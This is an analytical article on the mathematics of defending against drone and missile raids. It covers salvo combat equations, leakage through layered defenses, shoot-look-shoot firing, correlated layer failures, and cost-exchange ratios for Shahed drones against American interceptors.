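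The 486 scenarios also covered a narrow range. The largest salvo had 18 missiles. Armstrong gave the defender as many ships as there were incoming missiles, and a hit did a third of a ship's worth of damage on average, so a salvo could disable only about a third of the fleet. The scenarios therefore included the point where damage begins but stopped well short of total loss. The simulation also used the same combat rules as the model, so it could show that Armstrong's approximations were sound but not that real missile battles follow those rules.

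### Firing first and firing blind

Hughes's basic equations assume that both sides fire at once. *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire* (Armstrong, 2013) covers the case where one side attacks first and only the other side's survivors fire back. Suppose four Blue ships fight five Red ones. Each ship fires four missiles, can stop two incoming missiles and is disabled by three hits. If both sides fire together, Blue loses all four ships. If Blue fires first, it disables two Red ships, and the remaining three disable only 1.33 Blue ships.

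Armstrong applies this to the Battle of the Coral Sea in 1942, where American and Japanese carriers attacked each other at about the same time. With two carriers on each side, as in the battle, the model gives an average American loss of 1.82 carriers. An American first strike would have cut that to 0.17, while a third carrier without a first strike would have cut it only to 1.57. A warship facing drones launched from far inland has no chance of a first strike unless another force can reach the launch sites.

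*The Salvo Combat Model with Area Fire* (Armstrong, 2015) covers attackers who know only roughly where their targets are. It adds a term, m, which is the area one weapon affects divided by the whole area in which the targets may be. If Blue hides B ships there, only a share mB of the missiles head toward a real ship, and Blue's loss is (αA × mB − zB)/x. If a single warship puts out three convincing radar decoys, mB is a quarter.

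If the four ships in the example put out three decoys each, damage begins at 320 drones instead of 80 and is total at 384 instead of 96. Both thresholds are four times as high, but the raid still has to grow by only 20 percent to go from the first damage to total damage. This assumes that the ships do not fire at drones heading for decoys. If they cannot tell which drones those are, they waste interceptors and the benefit shrinks.

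A ship must also use area fire against launchers it cannot see. Armstrong cites a thesis by C. M. Mahon on ships fighting missile trucks hidden on shore. In Mahon's examples, between 0.4 and 8 percent of the ships' shells headed toward a real target, while the trucks could aim at the ships.

### Drones in place of missiles

The fractional exchange ratio is undefined when the defender cannot reach the attacker's launchers, because the attacker's share of launchers lost is zero and the ratio divides by it. Counting drones instead does not help, since a one-way attack drone is lost whether it succeeds or fails. The defender can at best lose nothing and face another raid later, so analysts usually compare what each side spends.

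The idea of a pulse fits less well when drones arrive slowly. Hughes's equation treats z as a fixed number, but the number of drones a gun can stop depends on how long it has targets. If each of the four ships can stop two drones a minute and the raid of 96 passes over in ten minutes, they stop 80, and the remaining 16 disable all four ships. If the same raid takes twelve minutes, they can stop all 96. Armstrong did not think the salvo model suited the more than 1,500 rockets that militants fired from Gaza in the fall of 2012, because they came in sporadic streams instead of coordinated salvos. A night-long raid by propeller drones over a whole country may be closer to those streams than to a missile attack on a fleet.

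A ship has more staying power against smaller warheads. *Distributed Maritime Operations*, a recent analysis by retired U.S. Navy captain Cowden, uses a rule of thumb that about 1,320 pounds of modern explosive puts an 8,000-ton ship out of action. That equals 2.64 hits from missiles with 500-pound warheads, or about 13 hits from drones with hypothetical 100-pound warheads. With that staying power in the four-ship example, damage would still begin at 80 drones, but disabling every ship would take about 133.

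Cowden calls the number of hits probably the most controversial part of these calculations, and history supports him. At Okinawa the destroyer *Laffey* survived five kamikazes, crewed aircraft used as one-way weapons, while in the Falklands War a single missile sank the British destroyer *Sheffield*. A rule based on the weight of explosive also ignores where the weapon hits. A small drone that wrecks a ship's main radar could put the ship out of the battle without threatening to sink it.

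Staying power, the number of hits that puts a ship out of action, makes even less sense for a city, which has thousands of separate targets and no such number. For a city, the useful part of the equation is the subtraction N − zB, which gives the number of drones that get through. Damage keeps growing with each extra drone that gets through, whereas damage to a fleet levels off once no ships are left. Each city also has its own threshold at which its defense is overwhelmed.

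Decoys use up the defense's capacity without adding hits. Suppose a third of the 96 drones carry no warhead and the crews cannot tell them from the armed ones. Sixteen drones still get through, but only about eleven explode, which is enough to disable nearly three ships. The 64 armed drones alone would have done no damage. Sensors that let crews identify the decoys would shift the result back toward the defender.

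The equation also has no term for magazine depth. Cowden notes that short-range defenses can often reload between attacks, but TWZ's *The Compelling Case For Arming U.S. Navy Warships With Drone Swarms* argues that cheap one-way drones can use up a ship's scarce interceptors as well as endanger it. If each of the four ships carries 75 interceptors and fires 25 at every raid, three raids of 80 drones do no damage but leave the ships with no interceptors for a fourth. The salvo equation gives a perfect defense for each of the first three raids when applied to them separately.

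### What the equation cannot show

A threshold is only as accurate as the estimate of z, which depends on much besides hardware, including tactics. Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, simulated interceptor drones protecting valuable targets from an opposing swarm that could dodge. When the defenders used tactics that anticipated the intruders' moves, their chance of stopping every intruder rose from 94.6 to 96.8 percent, which cut failures by about two-fifths with no extra interceptors. The absolute gain was small because the defenders were already winning nearly every time.

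How a model represents losses also matters. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) adds movement and calculates the smallest number of defenders that makes the chance of losing a valuable ship to 50 attackers essentially zero. That number changes with the attrition model, even when the attackers and the target are the same. In a larger test with 2,066 attackers and 200 defenders, two of the three attrition models came much closer to a random simulation than the third, in which the defenders could benefit from a physically impossible effect.

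Hughes never meant the equations to forecast battles. His student Thomas Beall tested simple naval models against 14 battles of the two world wars. The models reproduced the main results when he supplied what had happened, including which ships fired, for how long and how accurately. Hughes writes that no model, however complex, could have reproduced the battles without those details. Cowden likewise calls the salvo equations "analytical tools, not predictive ones."

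Salvo equations measure an attack only by its hits. At Jutland in 1916, German torpedo boats attacked the British battle line and hit nothing, but the British commander turned away and the German battleships escaped. A salvo equation would score that attack as zero, along with a drone raid that hit nothing but forced a fleet to leave the area it was protecting.

A defender also cannot infer the threshold from a record of successful interceptions alone. Suppose the four ships have stopped raids of 60, 70 and 80 drones without a hit. Those results are equally consistent with a limit of 80 drones or 300, because in Hughes's model a defense stops every drone until it reaches its limit. The crews could estimate their limit from how many interceptors they had left and how long each gun was busy, but an outsider who sees only the interception rate could not.

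## How many drones get through several layers of defense

Leakage models calculate how many drones remain after each layer of defense. Unlike Hughes's salvo equation, they allow for defenders missing some drones even in small raids.

### Layers with capacity to spare

If p is a layer's kill probability, a drone gets past that layer with probability 1 − p. Suppose three layers can each fire at every drone that reaches them, and a miss in one layer makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of passing all three is then the product of the chances of passing each:

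leakage rate = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

If three layers have kill probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the share of drones that gets through is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, so three fairly poor layers stop 94 percent of the drones. As long as every layer has spare capacity, the size of the raid and the order of the layers don't affect this share.

38 North's *Layered Defenses and Interceptor Efficiency*, an analysis of missile defense in South Korea, calculates how much a second layer lowers the success rate each interceptor needs. In its example, 50 missiles arrive, each layer fires two interceptors at every missile that reaches it, and the defenders want a 75 percent chance of stopping all 50. Each interceptor must succeed about 92 percent of the time with one layer, but only 72.5 percent with two. Much of this gain comes from extra shots, since two layers may fire four interceptors at a missile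 instead of two. On paper, a single layer that fired four would do just as well. A separate layer is worth its cost only if it has other advantages, such as giving crews time to see whether the first shots worked or failing for different reasons than the first layer.

### Layers that fill up

If N drones reach a layer whose engagement capacity is c, the layer fires on N or c, whichever is smaller. The number of drones that leave the layer is therefore

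N − p × min(N, c)

In this example, the three layers have capacities of 100, 60 and 40. In a raid of 100 drones, the outer layer destroys 70, the middle layer destroys 18 of the remaining 30, and the inner layer destroys six of the remaining 12. Six drones get through, as the simple product predicts. The table shows the results for larger raids against the same defense.

| Drones launched | Past the outer layer | Past the middle layer | Leakers | Leakage rate |
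|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 12 | 6 | 6% |
| 130 | 60 | 24 | 12 | 9% |
| 146 | 76 | 40 | 20 | 14% |
| 200 | 130 | 94 | 74 | 37% |
| 300 | 230 | 194 | 174 | 58% |

The outer layer reaches its limit in an attack of 100 drones, the middle layer at 130 and the inner layer at 146. Above 146, the three layers destroy 70, 36 and 20 drones, a total of 126, and every additional drone gets through. Below 100, each additional drone increases the number that get through by 0.06 on average. Because the layers reach their limits one after another, the number of drones getting through rises more gradually than damage does in the salvo equation.

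The more useful improvement therefore depends on the size of the raid. Raising the inner layer's kill probability from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the number of leakers from six to three in a raid of 100, but only from 174 to 164 in a raid of 300. Doubling the outer layer's capacity removes 70 leakers in the raid of 300 but none in the raid of 100.

Decoys use up each layer's capacity just as armed drones do. If 100 armed drones arrive with 100 decoys that crews cannot distinguish from them, 74 aircraft get through, about 37 of them armed. Without the decoys, only six armed drones would get through.

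Like the salvo equation, this formula treats capacity as a fixed total, although a layer can be overwhelmed for a few minutes and idle for the rest of the night. Queuing models handle this better. *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (2022) treats incoming missiles as a line waiting for interception and calculates the chance that one gets through. Suppose a gun needs one minute per drone, drones arrive at random, one every two minutes on average, and any drone that arrives while the gun is busy flies past. A third of the drones get past without being fired on, although the gun could handle twice as many if they came evenly spaced. If ten such guns cover the same area and face ten times the traffic, only about 2 percent get past this way, because one of the guns is usually free.

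### Shooting twice

Crews can fire more than once at a target within a single layer. At a kill probability of 0.7, two interceptors launched together both miss 9 percent of the time, so they destroy 91 percent of targets. The crew could instead fire one, check the result and fire again only if the target survived, a tactic called shoot-look-shoot. This also destroys 91 percent of targets, but uses an average of 1.3 interceptors per target because only three in ten targets need a second. A stock of 260 interceptors would cover 130 targets with paired shots and about 200 with shoot-look-shoot. The saving in interceptors grows with accuracy. Glazebrook and Washburn (2004), in *Shoot-Look-Shoot*, give the example of a weapon that works nine times in ten, which reaches 99 percent with an average of 1.1 shots instead of two.

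A crew needs time to see whether its first shot hit before it fires a second. Suppose a propeller drone flies three kilometers a minute and comes within range 30 kilometers out, and each attempt takes three minutes, including the interceptor's flight and the check afterward. The crew can make three attempts. A jet-powered drone flying three times as fast leaves time for only one. The first shot can also come from another layer. THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude, may engage a missile early enough for Patriot crews below to see the result before they fire.

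Large raids can leave a crew too little time to check the result of each shot, even when each drone is slow. If more than 100 drones attack a layer that has time for 100 shots, and each shot has a 70% chance of destroying its target, firing once at each of 100 drones destroys 70 on average. If the crew checks the result of every shot, checking takes as long as firing, and it can't fire while it checks, it manages only 50 shots and destroys 35 on average.

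Crews also have to judge correctly whether a shot destroyed its target. If they mistake one in ten surviving drones for destroyed, leakage at a kill probability of 0.7 rises from 9 to about 11 percent. This judgment is harder for warheads in space. In *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the American Physical Society notes that the United States has never tested its homeland missile defense in shoot-look-shoot mode, and doubts that US sensors could reliably confirm that an interceptor had destroyed a warhead.

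### Wilkening and the limit on extra shots

Missile defense analysts have studied leakage for decades. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, asked how well American defenses would have to work to be useful. Since he had nuclear, chemical and biological warheads in mind, he measured success by the chance that none got through. In his model, a defense that fires n interceptors at a warhead destroys it with probability

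K = T × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

Here k is the chance that one interceptor works. T is the chance that the defense detects and tracks the warhead, recognizes it as a warhead and passes the data to the interceptors. If K is the chance of stopping one warhead, the chance of stopping all W arriving warheads is K^W.

T stands outside the brackets because a failure to track a target makes every shot at it miss. Suppose T is 0.9 and k is 0.7. One interceptor per target stops 63 percent of targets, two stop 82 percent, three stop 88 percent and four stop 89 percent. Adding more interceptors cannot raise this above 90 percent.

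For an attack of ten warheads, Wilkening required an 80 percent chance of stopping all ten. No defense can meet that standard if T is below 0.978, however many interceptors it has. With T at 0.985, each interceptor needs about a 92 percent chance of destroying its target if crews fire two at each warhead, and about 70 percent if they fire four. He treats four as a reasonable maximum, partly because the radar has to track every interceptor in flight.

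He also shows a drawback of sorting decoys from warheads. Crews fire at every object they classify as a warhead, including some decoys, but a warhead they mistake for a decoy gets through unopposed. In the raid of 100 armed drones and 100 decoys, if crews learn to recognize and ignore half of the decoys, the number of armed drones that get through falls from 37 to 16. If the same rule also makes them ignore five armed drones, about 18 get through. Sorting is still well worth doing, but a stricter rule that made crews ignore more armed drones could cancel the benefit.

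In his calculations for the whole United States, shoot-look-shoot was not an obvious saving. Waiting to take a second shot leaves the interceptor less time to fly, so each site protects a smaller area, and he estimates that the country would need four to nine sites instead of one.

Defenses against drones can meet a less demanding standard than Wilkening's, because most drones carry ordinary explosives. A city can survive a 6 percent leakage rate that would be intolerable with nuclear warheads. But estimates of the kill probability k deserve as much suspicion as they did in 1999. The U.S. Army first claimed that Patriot had intercepted 96 percent of Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, while Wilkening puts the kill probability between 9 and 25 percent, and possibly lower. The poorly built missiles broke up and swerved on the way down, and their debris acted as unintended decoys.

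### Rationing interceptors through a long attack

Wilkening's calculation covers a single attack, but a crew facing a long series of threats must also save interceptors for the later ones. Atkinson and Kress (2025), in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, model a defender with a fixed stock of interceptors and several chances to fire at each threat. They assume that the threats are identical and arrive one at a time, and that the crew always knows whether an interceptor has worked. They look for firing plans that no other plan beats on both the number of threats that get through and the number of interceptors used.

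Atkinson and Kress's main example has 10 to 20 threats and a stock of 100 interceptors. At a kill probability of 0.7, firing up to five interceptors at each threat lets through about one threat in 400, whether they are fired together or in stages. Firing all five at once uses 75 interceptors on average. Firing one, looking to see whether it hit, and firing four more if it missed uses 33. Firing one, one and then three, with a look after each of the first two shots, uses about 24. At a kill probability of 0.9, the second look saves only about four interceptors, so Atkinson and Kress advise investing in sensors good enough for one look and doubt that further looks are worth the cost.

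The larger salvo should come last because the crew may not have to fire it. If each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of killing the drone, firing one and then two uses 1.6 interceptors on average, compared with 2.09 for firing two and then one.

If the attack is certain to use up the defender's interceptors, the best plan is never to have more than one in the air against the same threat. Each success then destroys a different target, so 100 interceptors with a 70% chance of success destroy 70 targets on average. Fired in pairs, they would destroy about 45.

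Atkinson and Kress then add jamming and lasers, which they treat as free and unlimited. An outnumbered defender should let these work first and hold its interceptors for the last opportunity. Suppose 300 drones approach, jamming brings down half of those it reaches, and crews can see which ones have fallen. If jamming comes first, 150 drones remain, and 100 interceptors reduce them to 80. If the interceptors go first, they leave 230, and jamming reduces those to 115. The order matters because only the interceptors are limited. Real defenses often use the worse order, firing interceptors first because long-range missiles reach farther than most jammers.

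The model fits a warship under occasional missile fire better than a city under a mass raid. Atkinson and Kress concentrate on small attacks because attackers often fire fewer than ten weapons at a time. They call the case of overwhelming numbers not very interesting, but that is the case that matters for raids of several hundred drones. They also note that a defender who cannot engage a whole raid at once may need different firing plans for different raid sizes.

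### When layers fail together

Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the share of drones that get through only if the layers fail independently, and layers often share equipment. In the first days of the U.S.-Israeli war with Iran in 2026, a strike hit and apparently destroyed the radar of an American THAAD battery in Jordan, according to a CNN satellite image analysis carried by the local TV station KQ2. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* points out that this type of radar can also feed data to Patriot batteries, so losing one can weaken two layers.

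Iran deliberately targeted such equipment. *The Eroding Shield* (2026), from the Washington think tank JINSA, argues that strikes on major radars and their links to interceptor batteries wore down the warning network the defense depended on. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) describes hits on radars and satellite communications at American bases in five Gulf countries. Measuring each layer separately before the war could not have shown how often the layers would fail together.

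Firing more interceptors helps less when they share a defect. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes a failed test that officials traced to a battery problem, which apparently affected every interceptor of two types and had not shown up in earlier tests. The American homeland missile defense system has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, by APS's count, and crews would fire four or five interceptors at each suspicious object. At that rate, four interceptors would succeed 96 percent of the time if failures were independent. If half of the failure rate came from a flaw they all shared, they would succeed about 77 percent of the time, and more shots would add almost nothing.

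Safety engineers write this as a separate term. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, shows that a small chance of a shared failure can outweigh all the independent ones. Let s be the chance that a shared cause disables every layer. For the three-layer defense,

leakage rate = s + (1 − s)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose all three layers depend on one radar, and it is out of action in one raid out of ten. If each raid has 100 drones, six get through when the radar works and all 100 when it doesn't. The average is 15.4 leakers per raid instead of six.

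Careful measurement of each layer alone would not reveal this. With the bad nights included, the layers' average kill probabilities are correctly measured as 0.63, 0.54 and 0.45. Multiplying the corresponding miss rates predicts 9.4 leakers, about 40 percent too few. *Defense in Depth* (2019), a paper on computer security, corrects the product by multiplying it by a dependence factor once for each layer after the first. In this example the factor is about 1.28. It describes the error, but an analyst can calculate it only from records of how the layers performed in the same raids.

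Adding a fourth layer with a kill probability of 0.5 on the same radar lowers the average from 15.4 leakers to 12.7, and even a hundred more layers on that radar could not bring it below ten. Giving the existing outer layer its own reliable radar instead lowers the average to 8.4 without adding guns, because that layer can still destroy 70 drones when the shared radar fails.

The shared radar matters less in a very large raid. With 300 drones, it raises average leakage only from 58 to 62 percent, because most of the drones would get through anyway.

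Layers can also fail together because some drones are harder to stop than others. Suppose each of three layers has a kill probability of 0.9 against half the drones in a raid and 0.5 against the other half, which fly lower or faster. Each layer averages 0.7 against the whole raid, so the product formula predicts leakage of 2.7 percent. Actual leakage is 6.3 percent, because the drones that survive the outer layer are mostly the hard ones. In the extreme case, drones fly through a blind spot that no radar covers, and every layer misses them.

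Militaries connect their layers because shared equipment also has benefits. 38 North notes that Patriot crews who receive THAAD radar data could launch before their own radar detects the target, and in some cases protect nearly twice the area. If a common network raised the three kill probabilities to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, leakage in a raid of 100 drones would fall from 6 to 2.4 percent when the network worked. If its failure disabled all three layers, the network would be worth having only if it failed in fewer than about one raid in 27. If crews could fall back on their own radars and old kill probabilities, it would be worth having however often it failed.

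## Cost-exchange ratios and what they measure

Leakage models give the share of drones that get through, but they leave out what each side paid. Americans argued over similar cost comparisons in the 1980s, after President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative to defend against Soviet nuclear missiles.

### Nitze's test

On February 20, 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, said in a speech in Philadelphia that the United States should deploy a missile defense only if it was feasible, could survive a direct attack, and was "cost-effective at the margin." Michael Krepon explains in *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) that the last condition required an additional unit of defense to cost less than an additional unit of nuclear offense. Time magazine reported Nitze's reasoning that if new missiles were cheaper than new defenses, each side would look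 for ways to overwhelm the other's defenses, and the arms race would get worse.

A defense can be cost-effective at the margin even if it costs more in total than the attacking force. Suppose a defense costs $50 billion to set up, and after that the defender can offset each new enemy missile for $10 million. If each new missile costs the attacker $20 million, the defense is cost-effective at the margin. The $50 billion doesn't count because adding a missile doesn't make the defender spend it again.

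Krepon thinks that the ambitious national defenses Reagan's hawks wanted could not meet the cost test, and that Nitze used it to keep them from blocking cuts in nuclear weapons. In the same decade, the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that costs change with technology and doctrine, and that the cost-exchange ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose the program. One Soviet claim, which the paper called extreme, was that countermeasures would cost 1 or 2 percent as much as the defense. Both camps were guessing, since nobody had built the defense. Drones and interceptors have prices, but analysts compare them in several ways.

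### Four measures of one raid

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spends to send it. News reports usually give its simplest version, the price of one interceptor divided by the price of one drone. In The News' *Iran's drones cost a fraction of US weapons shooting them down*, the head of a Texas drone company puts the ratio for Iranian drones at 10:1 at best, and perhaps 60:1 or 70:1. *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, from the NATO-affiliated air power center JAPCC, gives ratios from 2:1 to 100:1 for NATO ships in the Red Sea.

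The defender's cost per kill includes the interceptors that miss. If each shot has a kill probability of p, crews who fire one interceptor at a time and check the result use an average of 1/p interceptors per kill, which cost c/p at a price of c each.

The attacker's cost per leaker is what it spends, on average, to get one drone through, calculated as the price of a drone divided by the leakage rate. Another measure compares the defender's spending with the damage its interceptors prevent.

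Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 drones costing $50,000 each attack a town. The defenders' interceptors cost $40,000 each and work half the time. The crews fire one at each drone, then one more at each survivor. They use 150 interceptors, destroy 75 drones and let 25 through, each of which does $500,000 of damage.

| Measure | Result | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|
| Price ratio | $40,000 interceptor against a $50,000 drone | Defender |
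| Defender's cost per kill | $80,000 to destroy a $50,000 drone | Attacker |
| Attacker's cost per leaker | $200,000 to do $500,000 of damage | Attacker |
| Cost against damage averted | $6 million to prevent $37.5 million of damage | Defender |

The last two rows can favor opposite sides because one side's gain in money is not the other's loss. The attacker spends $5 million and does $12.5 million of damage, so the raid was worth launching if the attacker's goal is damage. The defender spends $6 million on interceptors and prevents another $37.5 million of damage, so they were also worth firing.

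The cost per kill is the measure closest to Nitze's test. One more drone costs the attacker $50,000 and costs the defender $80,000 to destroy, so this defense fails the test. Dividing the defender's whole bill by the attacker's gives a more favorable ratio of 1.2, but that ratio improves when the crews fire less, and it would be zero if they never fired. If they fired only once at each drone, their bill would fall to $4 million and the ratio to 0.8, but 25 more drones would get through and do another $12.5 million of damage.

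### What a Shahed costs

Most news reports price a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000. Much of that range comes from a few early estimates, which Hollenbeck and colleagues list in CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* (February 2025). An Israeli missile expert suggested $20,000 to $30,000 in January 2023, a British analyst who had inspected the parts of a captured drone put the figure near $80,000, and Forbes Ukraine used $50,000. Hollenbeck and colleagues used $35,000, halfway between the lowest estimate and the Forbes one, to calculate what Russia paid per target struck. In May 2026, CSIS's reference page *Shahed-131 and 136* gave $20,000 to $50,000, but it cited the 2025 study, so it adds little evidence for that range.

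Export prices are far higher than estimated production costs. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is committed to advancing drone technology*, emails that hackers leaked in February 2024 showed Iran asking Russia for $375,000 per drone. They agreed on $193,000 each for 6,000 drones, or $290,000 each for 2,000. The Estonian report also cites an estimate of $48,800 for Russia's cost to build a Geran-2, while Khomenko's *From $300K to $70K* cites a Ukrainian intelligence figure of about $70,000.

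Iran's own cost to build a Shahed may be much lower. Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) reports an unverified figure of 6 billion rials, or about $4,000, from an academic in Tehran. The article checks this figure against the cost of tractors. A basic Iranian tractor costs about $7,000 to make and a comparable American one about $35,000, a ratio of one to five. Applying that ratio to LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, which costs $35,000, gives $7,000.

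This method assumes that Iranian factories make drones as cheaply, relative to American ones, as they make tractors. That is doubtful for the imported electronics, which Iran has to buy under sanctions. The exchange rate also distorts the dollar figure. At the early 2025 rate behind the tractor estimate, 6 billion rials would have been about $6,200, so the fall of the rial alone makes the drone look a third cheaper. Still, the article makes a good case that Iran's cost is below $35,000, because Iran is unlikely to need as much money as the United States to build a simpler drone with cheaper labor.

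The choice among these drone prices can change a ratio almost thirtyfold. A Sidewinder, a short-range American missile, costs $447,000, which is 2.3 times the price of a $193,000 drone, 13 times that of a $35,000 drone and 64 times that of a $7,000 drone. The export price is the right one for Russia in the years when it was buying from Iran, and the production cost is right for Iran.

### What interceptors cost

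American interceptors are easier to price because the Pentagon publishes its budgets. Cancian and Park took their prices in CSIS's *Last Rounds?* (April 2026) from the fiscal 2026 budget documents. Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026) lists their figures for the large interceptors. Other published prices for the same missiles can be very different.

| Interceptor | Cancian and Park | Other published figures |
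|---|---|---|
| Standard Missile-3 | $28.7 million | $9 million |
| THAAD | $15.5 million | $12.8 million and $20.6 million |
| Standard Missile-6 | $5.3 million | $3.9 million or more |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $3.9 million | $4.4 million and $5.0 million |
| AMRAAM | $1.03 million | $2.0 million to $2.7 million |
| Sidewinder AIM-9X | $447,000 | $500,000 to $550,000 |

The first four missiles defend ships and bases against the hardest targets. AMRAAM and Sidewinder are fighter missiles that some ground launchers also fire.

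*The Cost of Interception* (Pryhodko, 2026) shows how order size changes the average price of an interceptor. The Pentagon bought 32 THAAD interceptors in fiscal 2022 at an average of $11.9 million, and planned to buy 12 in fiscal 2025 at an average of $20.6 million. The flyaway price, which covers the missile but not items such as spare parts and support equipment, rose only from $9.6 million to $12.8 million. Most of the increase in the average therefore came from spreading other costs over fewer missiles.

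Patriot prices differ for a similar reason. The $9.8 billion contract in the U.S. Army's *US Army awards $9.8 billion contract, enhancing readiness and lethality* works out to $5.0 million for each of 1,970 missiles, but it also covers associated hardware. The budget request in Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Seeks 2,798 Patriot PAC-3 MSE Interceptors* comes to $4.4 million each. Foreign customers also pay more. Pryhodko puts the price of an exported AMRAAM at $2 million to $2.7 million, which includes a larger support package and a share of the development costs.

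The low figure for the Standard Missile-3 comes from Peter Mitchell, a U.S. Army air defense officer, in the Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*. He may have meant an older variant, since Cancian and Park priced the latest one. heltaher's *Drone Warfare Expert Report* gives $50,000 per interceptor for Iron Dome, the Israeli system that stops short-range rockets. That figure comes from a personal website and is less reliable than the budget figures.

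A buyer deciding whether to order 100 more missiles should use the marginal price, while an auditor adding up the cost of a whole program should use the average. The choice can change whether an interceptor counts as cheaper than its target. APKWS, for example, is an unguided rocket with a laser guidance kit added. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* puts the kit at $15,000 to $20,000 and the complete round at about $35,000, so a $30,000 drone costs more than the kit but less than the round. An air force that already has a large stock of old rockets can reasonably count only the kit.

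### What the price ratio leaves out

American warships in the Red Sea fired $2 million Standard Missile-2s at Houthi drones that reporters priced at $2,000, a ratio of 1,000 to one. Wes Rumbaugh argues in CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* that those missiles protected a route that carried about 10 percent of the world's seaborne trade. Cheaper missiles with a shorter range could have defended the warship but not the merchant ships around it. Letting a threat come close is also risky. When the destroyer *Gravely* stopped a cruise missile with its rapid-fire gun, the rounds probably cost less than the missile, but the missile had come within a mile of a $2 billion ship.

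Mitchell argues that the only relevant comparison is between an interceptor and the loss it prevents. By that standard, a $4 million Patriot missile is cheap beside a $13 billion aircraft carrier. But the comparison also has to include how likely the loss was. A $4 million interceptor that protects a $2.5 billion destroyer pays for itself if it cuts the chance of losing the ship by more than 0.16 percentage points. Most shots at a ballistic missile would easily exceed that threshold, but a shot at one small drone might not. If a ship fires ten interceptors at ten drones, the comparison also can't count the ship's full value once for each interceptor.

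Protecting a valuable target doesn't always require an expensive weapon. If a $35,000 rocket would have stopped the drone just as reliably, firing a $4 million missile wasted almost all of its price. Mitchell accepts this for drones and calls using a Patriot missile on a $500 drone unsustainable. His main concern is that people will apply the same reasoning to ballistic missiles, for which he sees no cheap answer. Cost comparisons also don't settle what a life is worth. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) makes that point with the example of Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan where a single drone killed three soldiers in January 2024.

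The 2026 war with Iran allows a rough check of cost against damage. In CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, Cancian and Park put the damage to American bases at $4.0 billion to $9.4 billion, although the coalition intercepted up to 90 percent of the incoming weapons. If every intercepted weapon would have done as much damage as the average one that got through, the defenses prevented $36 billion to $85 billion of damage. The entire American munitions bill, including bombs and missiles fired at Iran, was $26.1 billion. The real saving was surely smaller, because each building can be destroyed only once and Iran would have run out of valuable ones to hit. The American bill also leaves out what allies paid for about half of the interceptions. Even so, the defender does much better in this comparison than in any ratio of missile prices to drone prices.

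The size of each side's budget also matters. If a defender spends four dollars for every dollar the attacker spends but has ten times as much money, the attacker runs out first. Dollar prices can be a poor guide to the burden of making a weapon, since a Shahed takes Iran roughly as much labor and material to build as a simple tractor. Phenomenal World notes that Iran's main tractor company builds 35,000 tractors a year under sanctions.

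Even a rich defender would run out of interceptors if it relied on Patriots to stop drones. By Pryhodko's count, Lockheed Martin delivered 620 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025. Phenomenal World cites an estimate of 18,540 to 24,460 drones a year from Russia's main Geran factory, or 30 to 40 drones for every interceptor delivered.

Interceptors also need launchers, radars and crews. The Congressional Research Service lists a cost of up to $1.27 billion without missiles, apparently for a Patriot battalion of four batteries. If such a battalion fired 500 missiles over its lifetime, its equipment would add about $2.5 million to the cost of each $4 million shot. A Shahed can take off from a rack on a truck, so including this equipment usually makes the comparison worse for the defender. Under Nitze's test, the equipment counts only when extra drones force the defender to buy more of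 it, which happens once a layer reaches its engagement capacity.

### Choosing what to shoot at

A defender can choose which weapons to fire at. Iron Dome's radar tracks each rocket, a computer predicts where it will land, and crews let it fall if it is heading for open ground. Suppose an attacker fires 100 rockets that cost $1,000 each, 60 of them are heading for empty fields, and an interceptor costs $50,000. The ratio of interceptor price to rocket price is 50 to one. If the crew fires one interceptor at each of the other 40 rockets, the defender spends $2 million against the attacker's $100,000, a ratio of 20 to one.

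A defender can use the cost per kill to decide which targets are worth an interceptor. An interceptor that costs c and destroys its target with probability p prevents, on average, p times the damage D that the target would have done. It is worth firing if pD is greater than c, which means that D must be greater than c/p, the cost per kill. In the raid on the town, that threshold is $80,000. For a $3.9 million Patriot missile that works 80 percent of the time, it is about $4.9 million.

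Israel applied the same principle to ballistic missiles in October 2024. Mitchell reports that when Iran fired about 200 in one night, Israel let through some that it judged less destructive to save interceptors. One-way attack drones offer fewer chances to do this. An unguided rocket follows a predictable arc, but a drone can turn at any point on its route, so its current heading doesn't show where it will strike. Accurate drones are also less likely to hit empty ground. Cancian and Park found no stray craters in satellite images of the American bases that Iran hit. The main targets a crew could safely ignore are decoys, if it can recognize them.

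### When an interceptor costs more than its price

A cost-exchange ratio that includes the value of what a defense protects is more favorable to expensive interceptors, but it understates their cost when they are scarce. If a crew fires an interceptor at a drone today and no factory can replace it before a ballistic missile arrives next week, the interceptor's real cost is the damage that missile does.

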